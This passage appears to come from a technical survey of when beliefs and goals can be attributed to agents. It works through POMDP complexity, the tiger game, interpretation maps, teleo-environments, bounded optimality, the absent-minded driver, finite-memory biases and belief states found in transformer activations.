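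Golowich and colleagues showed that planning in a POMDP still takes far more than quasi-polynomial time even if any two states produce clearly different observations, assuming, as most researchers suspect, that 3SAT requires exponential time. This is because two mixtures of states can produce similar observations even when no two single states do.

Another reply is that the model only describes behaviour. A planet follows its orbit without solving equations, and an agent might act as if it had solved a POMDP without solving it. In the one-shot tiger game, an agent can behave optimally by keeping track of the lead and opening a door when the lead reaches three. It could have acquired this rule through evolution, training or luck.

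The as-if defence works for one game at a time, but it is much weaker for a claim about all POMDPs. An agent that acted optimally in every dinner puzzle would be solving PSPACE-complete problems, however we described its internal workings. Evolution probably could not have done all the computation beforehand either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an optimal policy most likely has no implementation that uses only polynomial time and memory while the agent acts, even after unlimited computation in advance. The defence therefore supports attributing beliefs and goals to a particular agent in a particular environment, which is also how McGregor and colleagues use the model.

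### The observer's calculations

To judge whether some belief and goal explain what Anna did, the observer has to work out what she would have done if she had them. That means solving a POMDP for each candidate pair of belief and goal, even if Anna herself used a simple rule.

Suppose the observer considers ten possible goals, five views Anna might have of how often her flatmate moves things, and four views she might have of how reliable her eyes are. These combine into 200 POMDPs. A full solution covers every belief state, so different starting beliefs would need no extra planning, but practical solvers avoid computing full solutions. With a solver that searches only from the current belief state, twenty possible starting beliefs raise the number of candidates to 4,000. If Anna takes 36 actions, the observer may need 144,000 searches.

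People face this problem whenever they explain one another's behaviour. Someone who sees Harold at the locked library thinks of a few explanations within seconds. If the theory is that people do this by solving POMDPs, the tractable cognition thesis applies even more strongly to the onlooker than to Harold, who had to plan only his own trip.

One way to reduce the computation is to estimate the agent's policy without planning. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to estimate how likely each action would be, given a goal and a belief state. The method was tested on 600 questions about videos of people searching for household objects, which averaged about 36 actions each. The method answered 81.3% correctly, compared with 93.0% for human participants on a sample of the questions.

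The estimates can be wrong, and errors are more likely when a task requires more planning. In a separate test of household planning, Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of smaller models fell quickly as the number of steps grew, while the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, stayed accurate. So if a candidate goal fits the behaviour badly, the agent may not have that goal, or the language model may have misjudged what an agent with that goal would do.

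## When may beliefs and goals be attributed to a system?

Even if an observer had unlimited computing power and knew exactly how a system works, it wouldn't be obvious when the observer may attribute beliefs and goals to it. A thermostat turns the heating on when its sensor reads cold. We could say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, or only that a switch closes. Two formal definitions set conditions for attributing beliefs and goals. One requires knowledge of the system's internal states, and the other only of its policy.

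### Reading beliefs off internal states

A small gadget could play the one-shot tiger game using a counter and no probabilities. The counter starts at 0, goes up by one with each sound from the left and goes down by one with each sound from the right. The gadget listens until the counter reaches 3, when it opens the right-hand door, or −3, when it opens the left-hand door.

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) proposed a way to find beliefs in such a system. The observer chooses an attributed environment and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns a belief state ψ(m) to each internal state m. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input takes the system from m to m′, Bayesian filtering on that input updates ψ(m) to ψ(m′). This requirement does not apply to inputs that the attributed environment rules out.

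A system that passes this test reasons but need not want anything. Biehl and Virgo therefore added a condition on actions:

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

Here ω(m) is the system's output in state m, and π* is an optimal policy for a POMDP that the observer attributes to the system. In every internal state, the system must do what is best given the belief assigned to that state.

The gadget passes both tests if the observer interprets a count of k as odds of 5.67ᵏ that the tiger is on the left. The count then records the lead, so each sound takes the gadget to a state with the right new belief, and it opens a door at the optimal lead of three. (Biehl and Virgo state their definition for discounted problems without a fixed end, but the check is the same.)

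But a second interpretation also works. Suppose the observer says the gadget believes that its hearing is only 65% reliable and that meeting the tiger carries a penalty of 40, not 100. Each sound then multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and the beliefs are again consistent. Waiting for a lead of three is still optimal, with an expected total of −4.05, compared with −4.91 for stopping at two and −5.14 for waiting for four.

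| Count | Output | Probability that the tiger is on the left, if hearing is 85% reliable | The same, if hearing is 65% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Listen | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Listen | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| 2 | Listen | 0.970 | 0.775 |
| 3 | Open the right-hand door | 0.995 | 0.865 |

Nothing in how the gadget works favours one column over the other. Virgo and colleagues make this point about interpretations in general, though they leave open whether wider facts, such as what a device's designer intended or what evolution selected for, might settle the matter. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which uses a related kind of interpretation map, says that the choice of map belongs to the observer, not the system.

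### Only exact reasoners qualify

Biehl and Virgo state that their definition requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes agents that only approximate it. This is a serious restriction for studying limited agents, although it excludes fewer of them than one might expect. For example, a gadget that underreacts to every sound by the same amount still qualifies. If each sound only doubles the odds, the observer can interpret the gadget as believing that its hearing is two-thirds reliable and updating exactly on that belief.

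A gadget with a more selective fault doesn't qualify as a Bayesian reasoner about the tiger. Suppose that once the counter has left 0, it ignores every sound that contradicts the side it currently favours. If the tiger stays put and hearing is informative but imperfect, such a sound should always lower the probability of that side. But the gadget's internal state doesn't change, so the belief assigned to it can't change either. No assumed reliability for its hearing makes this consistent with Bayesian updating. An observer can use the definition to rule the gadget out, but not to describe it as close to Bayesian.

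Even a tiny random fault can rule out every non-trivial interpretation. Suppose the original counter has a loose wire, and one sound in a million sends it to any of its seven states at random. At a count of 1, a sound from the left could now lead to any state. Bayes' rule gives a single new belief for that sound, so all seven states must be assigned that belief, and no sound can change it. Virgo and colleagues prove that, for systems with finitely many states, whether an interpretation is consistent depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, and that a non-trivial interpretation exists only if some transitions are impossible.

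Every system has a trivial interpretation in which the hidden variable has only one possible value, so there is nothing to learn. The gadget with the loose wire has essentially no other interpretation, even though it behaves like the original in almost every game.

Virgo and colleagues expect similar consistency conditions to exist for approximate updating, but they don't supply them. The free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that also treats internal states as beliefs, does allow approximate inference. However, Biehl and Virgo point out that its original versions derive the attributed environment from the real one, so an observer using them can't describe a system as having a wrong model of its world.

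### Judging by behaviour alone

The second definition uses only the policy, because an observer often doesn't know a system's internal states and because differently built systems can behave identically. For example, a gadget that stored the full list of sounds and counted them again each time would play the tiger game exactly as the counter does. McGregor and colleagues developed this definition for readers in cognitive science, and the proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025).

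They replace the POMDP with a "teleo-environment", which combines an attributed environment with a goal. At each step, the teleo-environment receives the agent's action and returns an observation and a signal, either "success" or "nothing". The agent sees the observation but not the signal. Its goal is to make success happen at least once, and further successes make no difference.

Let P(π, ε) be the probability that policy π achieves at least one success in teleo-environment ε. The observer may attribute ε to an agent with policy π if

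P(π, ε) ≥ P(π′, ε) for every policy π′

McGregor and colleagues call this a permissible attribution, meaning that the observer can treat the agent as ideally rational, with the beliefs and goal that ε represents, without contradicting anything the agent does or would do. Here the goal is part of the environment, so changing one changes the other, whereas in a POMDP the observer can change the rewards without changing the rest of the model.

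*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises two objections to judging agency by behaviour. The first is that circumstances may prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could, and the second is that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside. The first is weak against this definition, because a full policy includes the system's responses to inputs that never arrive. The second still applies, and McGregor and colleagues accept it. They ask only whether a system behaves as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs something more.

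### Acting as if success has not yet come

The definition of an interpretation map simply demands Bayesian updating. In the behavioural definition, a version of it follows from optimality. The probability of succeeding at least once equals

Pr(success now) + Pr(no success now) × Pr(success later, given no success now)

What the agent does later affects only the last factor. An optimal policy must therefore do as well as possible after every history on the assumption that success hasn't come yet. If it did worse than that after some history, the agent could follow it up to that point, switch to a better continuation and raise its overall chance of success. (A limit on memory can make such a switch impossible.)

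So if an observer may attribute ε to an agent now, the observer may attribute an updated ε to it after the next step. The update uses Bayes' rule and conditions on the agent's action, its observation, and the assumption that the signal was "nothing". The agent never saw the signal, and the assumption may be false. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

In one example, an agent's first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to environment X. Otherwise, the step fails and takes it to environment Y. Action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y, but the agent can't tell which environment it is in. It should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and its action doesn't matter, while in Y only B brings success. Its overall chance of success is 1 if it chooses B and 0.9 if it chooses A.

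People reason the same way when they write again to a friend who may not have received their first letter. A sensible writer repeats all the essential news, because the second letter is needed only if the first was lost.

After the first step, ordinary Bayesian updating gives X a probability of 0.9. An agent with this belief and the goal of achieving a success from now on should choose A, so the observer can't use the belief to explain why the agent chooses B. Value-laden filtering makes the agent certain that it is in Y, which explains the choice.

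Alternatively, the observer can change the attributed goal so that only the first success counts, which McGregor and colleagues call single-success truncation. This doesn't change any policy's probability of succeeding at least once, so the same policies remain optimal. But it makes a second success in X impossible, so the observer can go back to ordinary updating.

| Attribution after the first step | Probability of X | Chance of a success from A | Chance of a success from B |
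|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating, with later successes counted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value-laden filtering | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary updating, with only the first success counted | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last two rows give the same action but describe different states of mind. One agent is sure that it has failed so far, while the other thinks it has probably succeeded and, if so, has nothing more to gain. The second description fits the letter writer much better, since she would say that her first letter had probably arrived. Her choice of what to write doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions, because an observer can explain the same choice by relying less on her beliefs and more on her goal.

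### A goal for every policy

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, so this kind of optimality cannot distinguish agents from other systems. Where success is impossible, nothing the system does makes a difference, and every policy is optimal. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that the attributed beliefs and goal determine everything it does. Yet every deterministic policy meets this requirement for some teleo-environment.

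The proof constructs an environment that tests whether an agent follows the policy. At each step, it produces a random observation and, with probability ¾, a success, as long as the agent has done exactly what the policy prescribes. After a single departure, the agent can never succeed again. An agent that follows the policy therefore eventually succeeds with probability 1, while an agent with any other policy has a probability below 1 because it might depart from the prescribed policy before its first success.

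Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on after a cold reading and off after a warm one, and a rival policy does the same except after one particular sequence of ten readings. For the rival to fail, each of those ten readings must occur without a success, which has probability ½ × ¼ = ⅛ each time. There must also be no success, with probability ¼, on the step where the rival departs from the thermostat's policy. The rival therefore fails about once in 4.3 billion runs, which is enough to make the thermostat's policy better. The same argument applies to every other rival.

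A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal when the agent is free to use any policy. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions. Its probability of success is the average of what it would get by always choosing the first action at that point and by always choosing the second. At least one of these alternatives does at least as well as the average, so the coin-tossing policy can't be the only optimal one. The uniquely optimal policies are therefore exactly the deterministic ones. This may not hold if the agent can only choose from a constrained class of policies.

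The theorem shows that being optimal for some environment doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. But an observer who names a particular environment and goal in advance can still be wrong. For example, an agent that opens a door at a lead of two isn't optimal for the one-shot tiger game with the stated payoffs, even though it is optimal for something else.

The attribution in the proof is also useless for prediction, which was Dennett's reason for treating something as a rational agent. It amounts to saying that the thermostat believes it will fail forever if it ever departs from its policy, so an observer must already know that policy to work out what the thermostat will do next.

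Unique optimality isn't a good guide to useful explanations either. McGregor and colleagues show that an environment can make a policy uniquely optimal only if an agent following that policy can never be certain of success and every observation always remains possible. Otherwise, after some history, the agent's behaviour would no longer matter. Most everyday goals fail this condition. Once Anna is holding her keys, the goal of finding them doesn't determine what she will do next, but it still explains why she searched.

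Even an observer who can see a machine's internal states can attribute beliefs and goals to any deterministic machine. The observer assumes an environment whose hidden state copies the machine's internal state and changes with each input in the same way. The observer then interprets each internal state as certainty that the environment is in the matching state, and assumes a reward for whatever output the machine gives in that state. Under this interpretation, the beliefs always update correctly and every output is optimal.

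### What a fixed problem rules out

Related results in statistics, called complete class theorems, do exclude some behaviour. They concern rules for making a decision from data when the true state of nature is unknown. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The theorems show, roughly, that a rule minimises expected loss for some prior (a set of initial probabilities for the states) if no other rule dominates it. Abraham Wald published an early version in 1947.

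Suppose an agent in the tiger game hears one sound, which is 85% reliable, and must then open a door. If it doesn't randomise, it has four rules to choose from.

| Rule | Chance of meeting a tiger on the left | Chance of meeting a tiger on the right | Initial probability of a tiger on the left that makes the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door away from the sound | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
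| Always open the right-hand door | 0 | 1 | 0.85 or more |
| Always open the left-hand door | 1 | 0 | 0.15 or less |
| Open the door the sound came from | 0.85 | 0.85 | None |

The first rule dominates the last, and no initial belief about the tiger makes the last one sensible. Unlike the teleo-environment results, this analysis can show that an agent has made a mistake, because it fixes the possible states, the reliability of the sounds and the losses, and lets the observer choose only the prior. If the observer could choose those too, the last rule would be optimal for an agent that thinks echoes make the tiger sound as if it is on the wrong side, or for one that wants to meet the tiger. An observer therefore has to hold something fixed before calling any behaviour irrational, although telling an unusual goal from a bias is a separate problem.

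McGregor and colleagues also compare their results with the representation theorems of decision theory, including Savage's. These theorems start from an agent's preferences and show that, if the preferences satisfy certain conditions, they match a ranking by expected value. The representation isn't unique, but the alternatives differ only by fairly simple transformations. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour instead, because an observer can't access preferences directly. We can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only if we know its beliefs, and vice versa. As a result, very different attributions can fit the same policy.

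### Agents and devices

Even if every system fits some goal, a goal may still describe some systems better than others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a statistical test. It describes a system either as a device, with a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, with a goal that it pursues more or less reliably. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of its numerical weights.

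The observer gives prior probability 1/2 to the system being a device and 1/2 to it being an agent, then divides the first half among many possible devices and the second among many possible goals. Let D be the average probability of the observed behaviour under the possible devices, weighted by their priors, and let G be the same average for agents with the possible goals. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour, is G/(G + D).

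Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. These combine in 24 ways, and there are four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons and takes a best step towards it except for occasional errors, whose rate the observer doesn't know in advance. In the experiments, they classified some paths as better described by devices and others by agents. An agent may also change its goal occasionally and still count as an agent.

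Suppose the triangle moves ten squares to the right across open floor, straight towards the red balloon, and none of the other balloons explains the path. In the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, the red goal has a prior of ¼ and gives this path a probability of 1/11, so G is about 0.023. The devices give D = 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or about 0.0035. The formulas therefore give a probability of 0.87 that the triangle is an agent, although a ball rolling towards the balloon would leave the same path.

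This answer depends heavily on how many goals the observer considers. If there are 400 possible goals and only the red balloon explains the path, G falls to about 0.0002 and the probability to 6%. More evidence would help here, since a ball that rolled on past the balloon would soon look like a device. But the result depends on the observer's prior expectations as well as on the system, which Orseau and colleagues acknowledge by calling their definition of agency relative.

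They also considered a much larger set of devices, every possible computer program, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. One such program takes a description of any goal and works out the best actions for it. Every agent can therefore be described as a device, and the description is longer only by the length of this planning program. This limits the evidence that a system is an agent rather than a device to a fixed amount, however long the observer watches.

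Penalising slow programs as well as long ones removes this limit, but it penalises devices for their computing time while ignoring the computation needed to find agents' optimal actions. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. This corrects the imbalance, but it doesn't measure how much computation planning would require of either the agent or the observer.

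McGregor and colleagues object that the test assumes well-defined classes of agents and devices, and they doubt that behaviour can separate the two even in principle. Their theorem supports them if every environment and every goal is allowed, because each deterministic device is then also an agent. The test avoids this result by considering only a few goals in a known environment, or by giving long descriptions little weight. It measures how well the simple goals the observer had in mind fit the behaviour, compared with simple mechanical rules. This does not establish that the system is an agent, but it is close to Dennett's own standard of successful prediction.

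The framework of McGregor and colleagues makes no such comparison. They concede that it only identifies which attributions are consistent with a policy and offers no way to tell which are better or more natural. It leaves out the idea that treating a system as rational is more productive for some systems than for others, which they call a "crucial missing component". They suspect the answer may lie in bounded rationality.

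## What happens to attributed beliefs when memory is limited?

An agent that remembers only the latest sound can't wait for a lead of three, however well it understands the tiger game. An observer can allow for this by comparing the agent's policy only with those the agent could carry out, called its constrained class. The agent is boundedly optimal if no policy in this class does better than its own. If the agent opens a door too early, the observer can then attribute this to its limited memory and still credit it with a correct understanding of the game.

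Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined bounded optimality for computer programs in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Given a machine M and a class of environments E, a program l* is bounded-optimal if

V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l that M can run

where V is the expected utility of running the program on M. The world carries on while the program computes, so slow programs lose utility without any separate charge for time. One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten zip codes. If it has little time for each letter, a crude reader that finishes may beat an accurate one that doesn't. The definition ranks whole programs and makes no demand on single actions, so the best program may sometimes take an action that is worse than another one available at that moment.

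A program with limited memory is usually modeled as a finite-state controller. Sonu and Doshi (2012), in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, describe it as a set of nodes, each with an action, and a rule that picks the next node after each observation. The gadget that played the tiger game with a counter was a controller with seven nodes, five for listening and two for opening a door. Its strategy is worth 5.16, and more nodes would not improve it because seven are enough for the unrestricted optimum. With five nodes, an agent can open at a lead of two, which is worth 3.99. With three, it can listen once and then open, which is worth −7.50.

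Finding the best small controller is hard, as the complexity results suggest. Sonu and Doshi explain that the standard improvement method adds nodes so quickly that the controller soon becomes unmanageable. Bounded policy iteration, developed by Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier, keeps the number of nodes fixed and replaces one node at a time with a better one. It can get stuck at a controller that no single replacement improves, even though a better controller of the same size exists. An observer who uses this method to predict a boundedly optimal agent may therefore predict the wrong behaviour.

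McGregor and colleagues apply the same idea in their behavioural definition by requiring a policy to succeed at least as often as every other policy in a constrained class T, which can be any set of policies. The observer has to justify the choice of T, since any agent is optimal within a narrow enough class. Even when T is well chosen, an agent with limited memory can act in ways that don't match what it should believe by then.

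### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, he won't remember whether he has already passed one, and he can't make notes.

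If he plans to exit whenever he sees an exit, he gets 0. If he plans always to continue, he gets 1. But suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He then reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25.

The driver has to randomise on the road, because tossing a coin in the bar would only choose between a plan worth 0 and a plan worth 1, which can't average more than 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with proving in 1957 that randomising at the moment of action can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same decision twice in one run and can't tell the two occasions apart. They call this absent-mindedness. An agent that learns something and later forgets it isn't absent-minded in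 this sense, so randomising can't improve on its best fixed plan.

### What does the driver believe at an exit?

Suppose the driver follows the best plan and makes 300 trips. He reaches the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so 60% of his arrivals are at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore give him a belief of 0.6 that he is at the first exit.

Now he reconsiders his plan. If he is at the first exit, continuing with probability p from here on is worth 4p − 3p², and if he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Weighted by his belief, the total is

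0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

When the driver reaches an exit, his expected payoff is 1.6 at p = 2/3 but 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he would rather continue with probability 1/3, even though that plan's expected payoff was only 1 when calculated from the bar. He has learnt nothing that could justify the change, because he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit.

The conflict is starker if the driver can't randomise. He plans to continue, arrives at an exit, thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, and calculates that exiting is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. But if he always exits, he can't have passed an exit already, so this must be the first and he should continue.

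The value of the trip is also puzzling. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that the driver, while still in the bar, would consider 4/3 a fair price for his trip, but would refuse to sell at that price as soon as he reached an exit, because he then values the trip at 1.6. They traced this discrepancy to how trips are counted. If each trip counts once, however many exits it passes, the discrepancy disappears, but the probability the driver assigns to being at the first exit becomes 2/3 instead of 0.6. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which of these beliefs is right, since it was made for agents that don't meet the same situation twice without knowing it.

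Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, while recognising that the same reasoning will apply there. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 1 if he is at the second exit. If he is at the first, continuing is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2, because he will then reach the second exit and continue there with probability 2/3. The expected value of continuing is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as exiting, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

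The reply works, but it means the driver's belief explains little about his choice. The two actions are worth the same, so he would do equally well at this exit by continuing for certain or by tossing a fair coin. The figure of 2/3 comes from the plan he made in the bar, and his belief at the exit is only consistent with it.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver should treat a change of mind now as no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They report that four of the published replies, including the one that makes this assumption, arrive back at the original plan from different assumptions. If the driver instead assumes that whatever he decides now will also apply at any later exit, the only stable strategy is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when evaluated at the bar. They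 conclude that the usual description of a decision problem leaves out details that matter once memory fails, such as whether an agent can revise its plan along the way. An observer who attributes a belief of 0.6 to the driver must therefore also specify how much of his future behaviour the driver thinks he controls.

### Where the updating fails

McGregor and colleagues use a simpler version in which the motorway has endless identical exits and the driver succeeds only by leaving at the second. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p). The best driver without memory tosses a fair coin at every exit and succeeds a quarter of the time. No other memoryless policy does as well, so the problem determines exactly which memoryless policy is optimal. That policy is randomised, and a randomised policy couldn't be the only optimal one if every policy were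 available.

At the start, the observer may attribute this problem to him, along with correct beliefs about the motorway. Suppose he tosses his coin at the first exit and continues. For an agent without limits, the attribution would stay permissible after value-laden filtering, which updates on the action and the observation and assumes that the agent hasn't succeeded yet. Here the update leaves only one possibility, that the next exit is the right one. Exiting there guarantees success and continuing guarantees failure, so an agent with this belief and this goal should exit, but the driver tosses his coin again and succeeds only half the time.

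McGregor and colleagues judge the driver only against other memoryless drivers who could have reached the same point, not against drivers who can remember, and some of those memoryless drivers still do better than he does. A driver who exits 99% of the time gets past the first exit on only one trip in a hundred, but then succeeds with probability 0.99. No driver is best at this point, because one who exits more often, say 99.9% of the time, does better still, and one who always exits never gets this far.

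McGregor and colleagues say in their shorter paper that no attribution to the driver can update by value-laden filtering, which is too strong if taken literally. The observer could say that the driver faces a world where success is impossible, so every policy is optimal at every step. That attribution survives every update but explains nothing. The observer could also attribute the original problem afresh at each exit, because the driver's policy never changes. But then the driver always believes that he is about to reach the first exit, and he never learns from passing one.

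### When attributed beliefs do update

McGregor and colleagues give a condition on the constrained class that rules out such failures. If the class is closed under splicing, value-laden filtering works for every agent that is optimal within it. A class is closed under splicing if, for any two of its policies and any history that either could produce, it also contains the policy that behaves like the first, except that after exactly that history it continues as the second would.

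The proof extends the argument for unlimited agents. If another member of the class had a better continuation after some history, splicing it onto the agent's policy would raise the overall chance of success. Closure guarantees that the spliced policy is in the class, so the agent couldn't have been optimal.

Under the splice, the driver would toss a coin to decide whether to leave at the first exit and, if he continued, would leave at the next with probability 0.99. He can't do this, because he would have to know that he had already passed an exit.

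Some limits still let us give an agent beliefs that update properly. Suppose an agent's hand slips, so that it takes each possible action with a probability of at least 1% whatever it intends. Any splice of two policies with this flaw has the same flaw, so the class is closed under splicing, and we can give such beliefs to an agent that is optimal within it. The class of deterministic policies is closed too. Closure is sufficient but not necessary. McGregor and colleagues state, without a full proof, that filtering also works for agents that may randomise at only one point in each run, although this class isn't closed.

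Memory limits violate the condition whenever the agent has more than one possible action. The spliced policy has to detect that a particular history has occurred and store that fact from then on, along with whatever else it was tracking. An agent limited to n memory states may already be using all of them.

The driver could be a special case, because he has a single memory state and his optimal policy involves chance. McGregor and colleagues therefore construct an example for any number n of memory states in which the best policy is deterministic. When n = 2, the agent can answer "1", "2" or "ready", and its first answer must be "ready". After that, the environment shows it a 1 or a 2 at random in each round, and it must repeat the last number it saw. A correct repetition succeeds with probability one half for a 1 and one quarter for a 2. After a wrong number, the agent can no longer succeed.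 Answering "ready" again gives it one last chance to succeed, with probability one half.

Two memory states are just enough to repeat both numbers perfectly, which would eventually bring success, but one state has to produce the opening "ready". The best two-state agent therefore repeats only the more valuable number. It answers "1" after a 1 and "ready" after a 2, and its chance of success is 2/3. (This follows the success formula of McGregor and colleagues. Their formal definition also lets a round succeed when the answer is wrong, and under that definition a two-state agent would do better to repeat only the 2.) With a third memory state, the agent would always succeed.

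After the agent gives its opening answer, the updated attribution contains only the task of repeating numbers. Under that attribution the agent should answer "2" after a 2, but it answers "ready". Again, another agent in the same class would do better from this point on. An agent that answers "ready" after a 2 only 1% of the time, and otherwise repeats the number, would fail at the opening in 99% of runs, but in the remaining 1% it would succeed with probability 0.993.

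The first answer and the later ones share a memory state, so the agent can't adjust one without the other. An observer can still explain the answer "ready" after a 2, but only by referring to the whole problem as it stood at the beginning. The observer can't give the ordinary explanation, that the agent acted on what it believed at the time. Similarly, an observer can explain the driver's coin toss well by his beliefs in the bar, but not by his updated beliefs on the road.

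### Why a coin can replace memory

Decision theory normally gives an agent no reason to randomise, except to break ties. Thomas Icard (2021), in *Why Be Random?*, looks for other reasons, since people and animals often seem to act randomly. He defends two, one of which is that a randomising device provably helps an agent with finite memory.

In the tiger game, for example, the five-node agent opens a door after a lead of two because it has no node for recording a lead of two while it keeps listening. Suppose that when it has a lead of one and hears another agreeing sound, it opens with probability 0.77 and otherwise ignores the sound, staying at a lead of one. Its expected total rises from 3.99 to 4.10. It discards some good evidence, but on average it needs more agreement before it opens, and it meets the tiger in about one game in 40 rather than one in 33.

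An observer who saw only these games would see the agent sometimes open after two agreeing sounds and sometimes not. Under a noisy-choice model, one of these choices would be an error. But with this memory, the agent scores higher by varying its choice than it would by always making the same one.

This gain is small compared with the gain from adding memory. Two more nodes would give the tiger player a value of 5.16. If the driver could remember passing one exit, the value of his trip would rise from 4/3 to 4 in the first version, and his chance of success would rise from 1/4 to 1 in the second.

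### Biases that suit a small memory

Andrea Wilson's *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014) asks how an agent with a few memory states should use them to learn which of two states of the world is true from a long series of signals. After each signal, there is a fixed chance that the series ends and the agent has to act. Wilson found that the best use of a small memory reproduces several well-known biases, including confirmation bias, sticking to an opinion despite contrary evidence, and polarisation, in which people with different starting opinions move further apart on hearing the same evidence.

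Stubbornness can help in a version of the tiger game where listening carries no penalty. The game lasts a long time, then ends without warning, and the agent must then name the tiger's door. The agent has three memory states: "left", "right" and "undecided". From "undecided", each sound moves it to the side the sound came from. After that, more sounds from the same side change nothing, but a sound from the other side may move it back to "undecided". If the game ends while it is undecided, it guesses.

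| How often a contrary sound makes the agent undecided | Chance of naming the wrong door in a long game |
|---|---|
| Every time | 9.9% |
| One time in 10 | 3.8% |
| One time in 100 | 3.1% |

An agent that responds to every contrary sound is undecided about 15% of the time, and has to guess if the game ends then. A stubborn agent, which ignores most contrary sounds, is rarely undecided. Because most sounds come from the tiger's side, it abandons a true opinion less often than a false one, so over time it usually holds the true one. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved a general limit in *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970). With three memory states and this quality of hearing, an agent's error rate can get arbitrarily close to 3.0%, but no lower.

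Stubbornness is a disadvantage in short games, because an agent that ignores nine out of ten contrary sounds needs about 12 sounds on average to give up a false opinion. Similarly, agents with a strong opinion in Wilson's model come close to ignoring new signals only when the series of signals is likely to be long. We could test this explanation by checking whether the same person is more open to contrary evidence when she expects to decide soon.

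The order of the evidence also matters. If the agent that responds one time in ten hears the tiger on the left and then on the right, it still favours the left nine times in ten. If the order is reversed, it favours the right just as often. Bayesian filtering gives each side a probability of 0.5 in both cases. An observer unaware of the memory limit would have to say that the agent trusts early sounds more than late ones, but the agent needn't believe this.

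The gadget that ignored every sound against its current side failed the test for being a Bayesian reasoner about the tiger. Wilson's result shows, however, that ignoring some contrary evidence can be the best policy in a constrained class. An observer can attribute correct initial beliefs about the game to an agent that follows such a policy, even though no consistent series of later beliefs fits its memory states.

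Wilson's agent learns about a fixed fact, whereas Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2012), in *I'm Doing as Well as I Can*, studied an agent in a world that changes from time to time. The agent repeatedly uses noisy signals to choose between a safe action and a risky one, such as an investment. They modelled it as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states. A simple family of these automata comes close to the best possible performance as the number of states grows, and its behaviour resembles that of people in experiments. The resemblance is qualitative, so it is better evidence that a small memory could produce such behaviour than that people's memories work this way.

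### Belief states inside trained networks

The memory states of these automata are simple enough to list, but in a trained neural network an observer has to search for belief states among thousands of numbers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this search in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and the residual stream is the set of numbers that it passes from one layer to the next.

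Researchers trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from a hidden Markov model, which is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. Because they knew the process, they could calculate the exact belief state after any sequence by Bayesian filtering. They looked for a linear map from the network's activations to these belief states. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and the points that filtering could reach formed a fractal. The mapped activations reproduced that fractal, although the network was trained only to predict symbols.

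In another process, some belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The network distinguished these states too, with the information spread over several layers. It therefore carried more information about the future than it needed to predict the next symbol.

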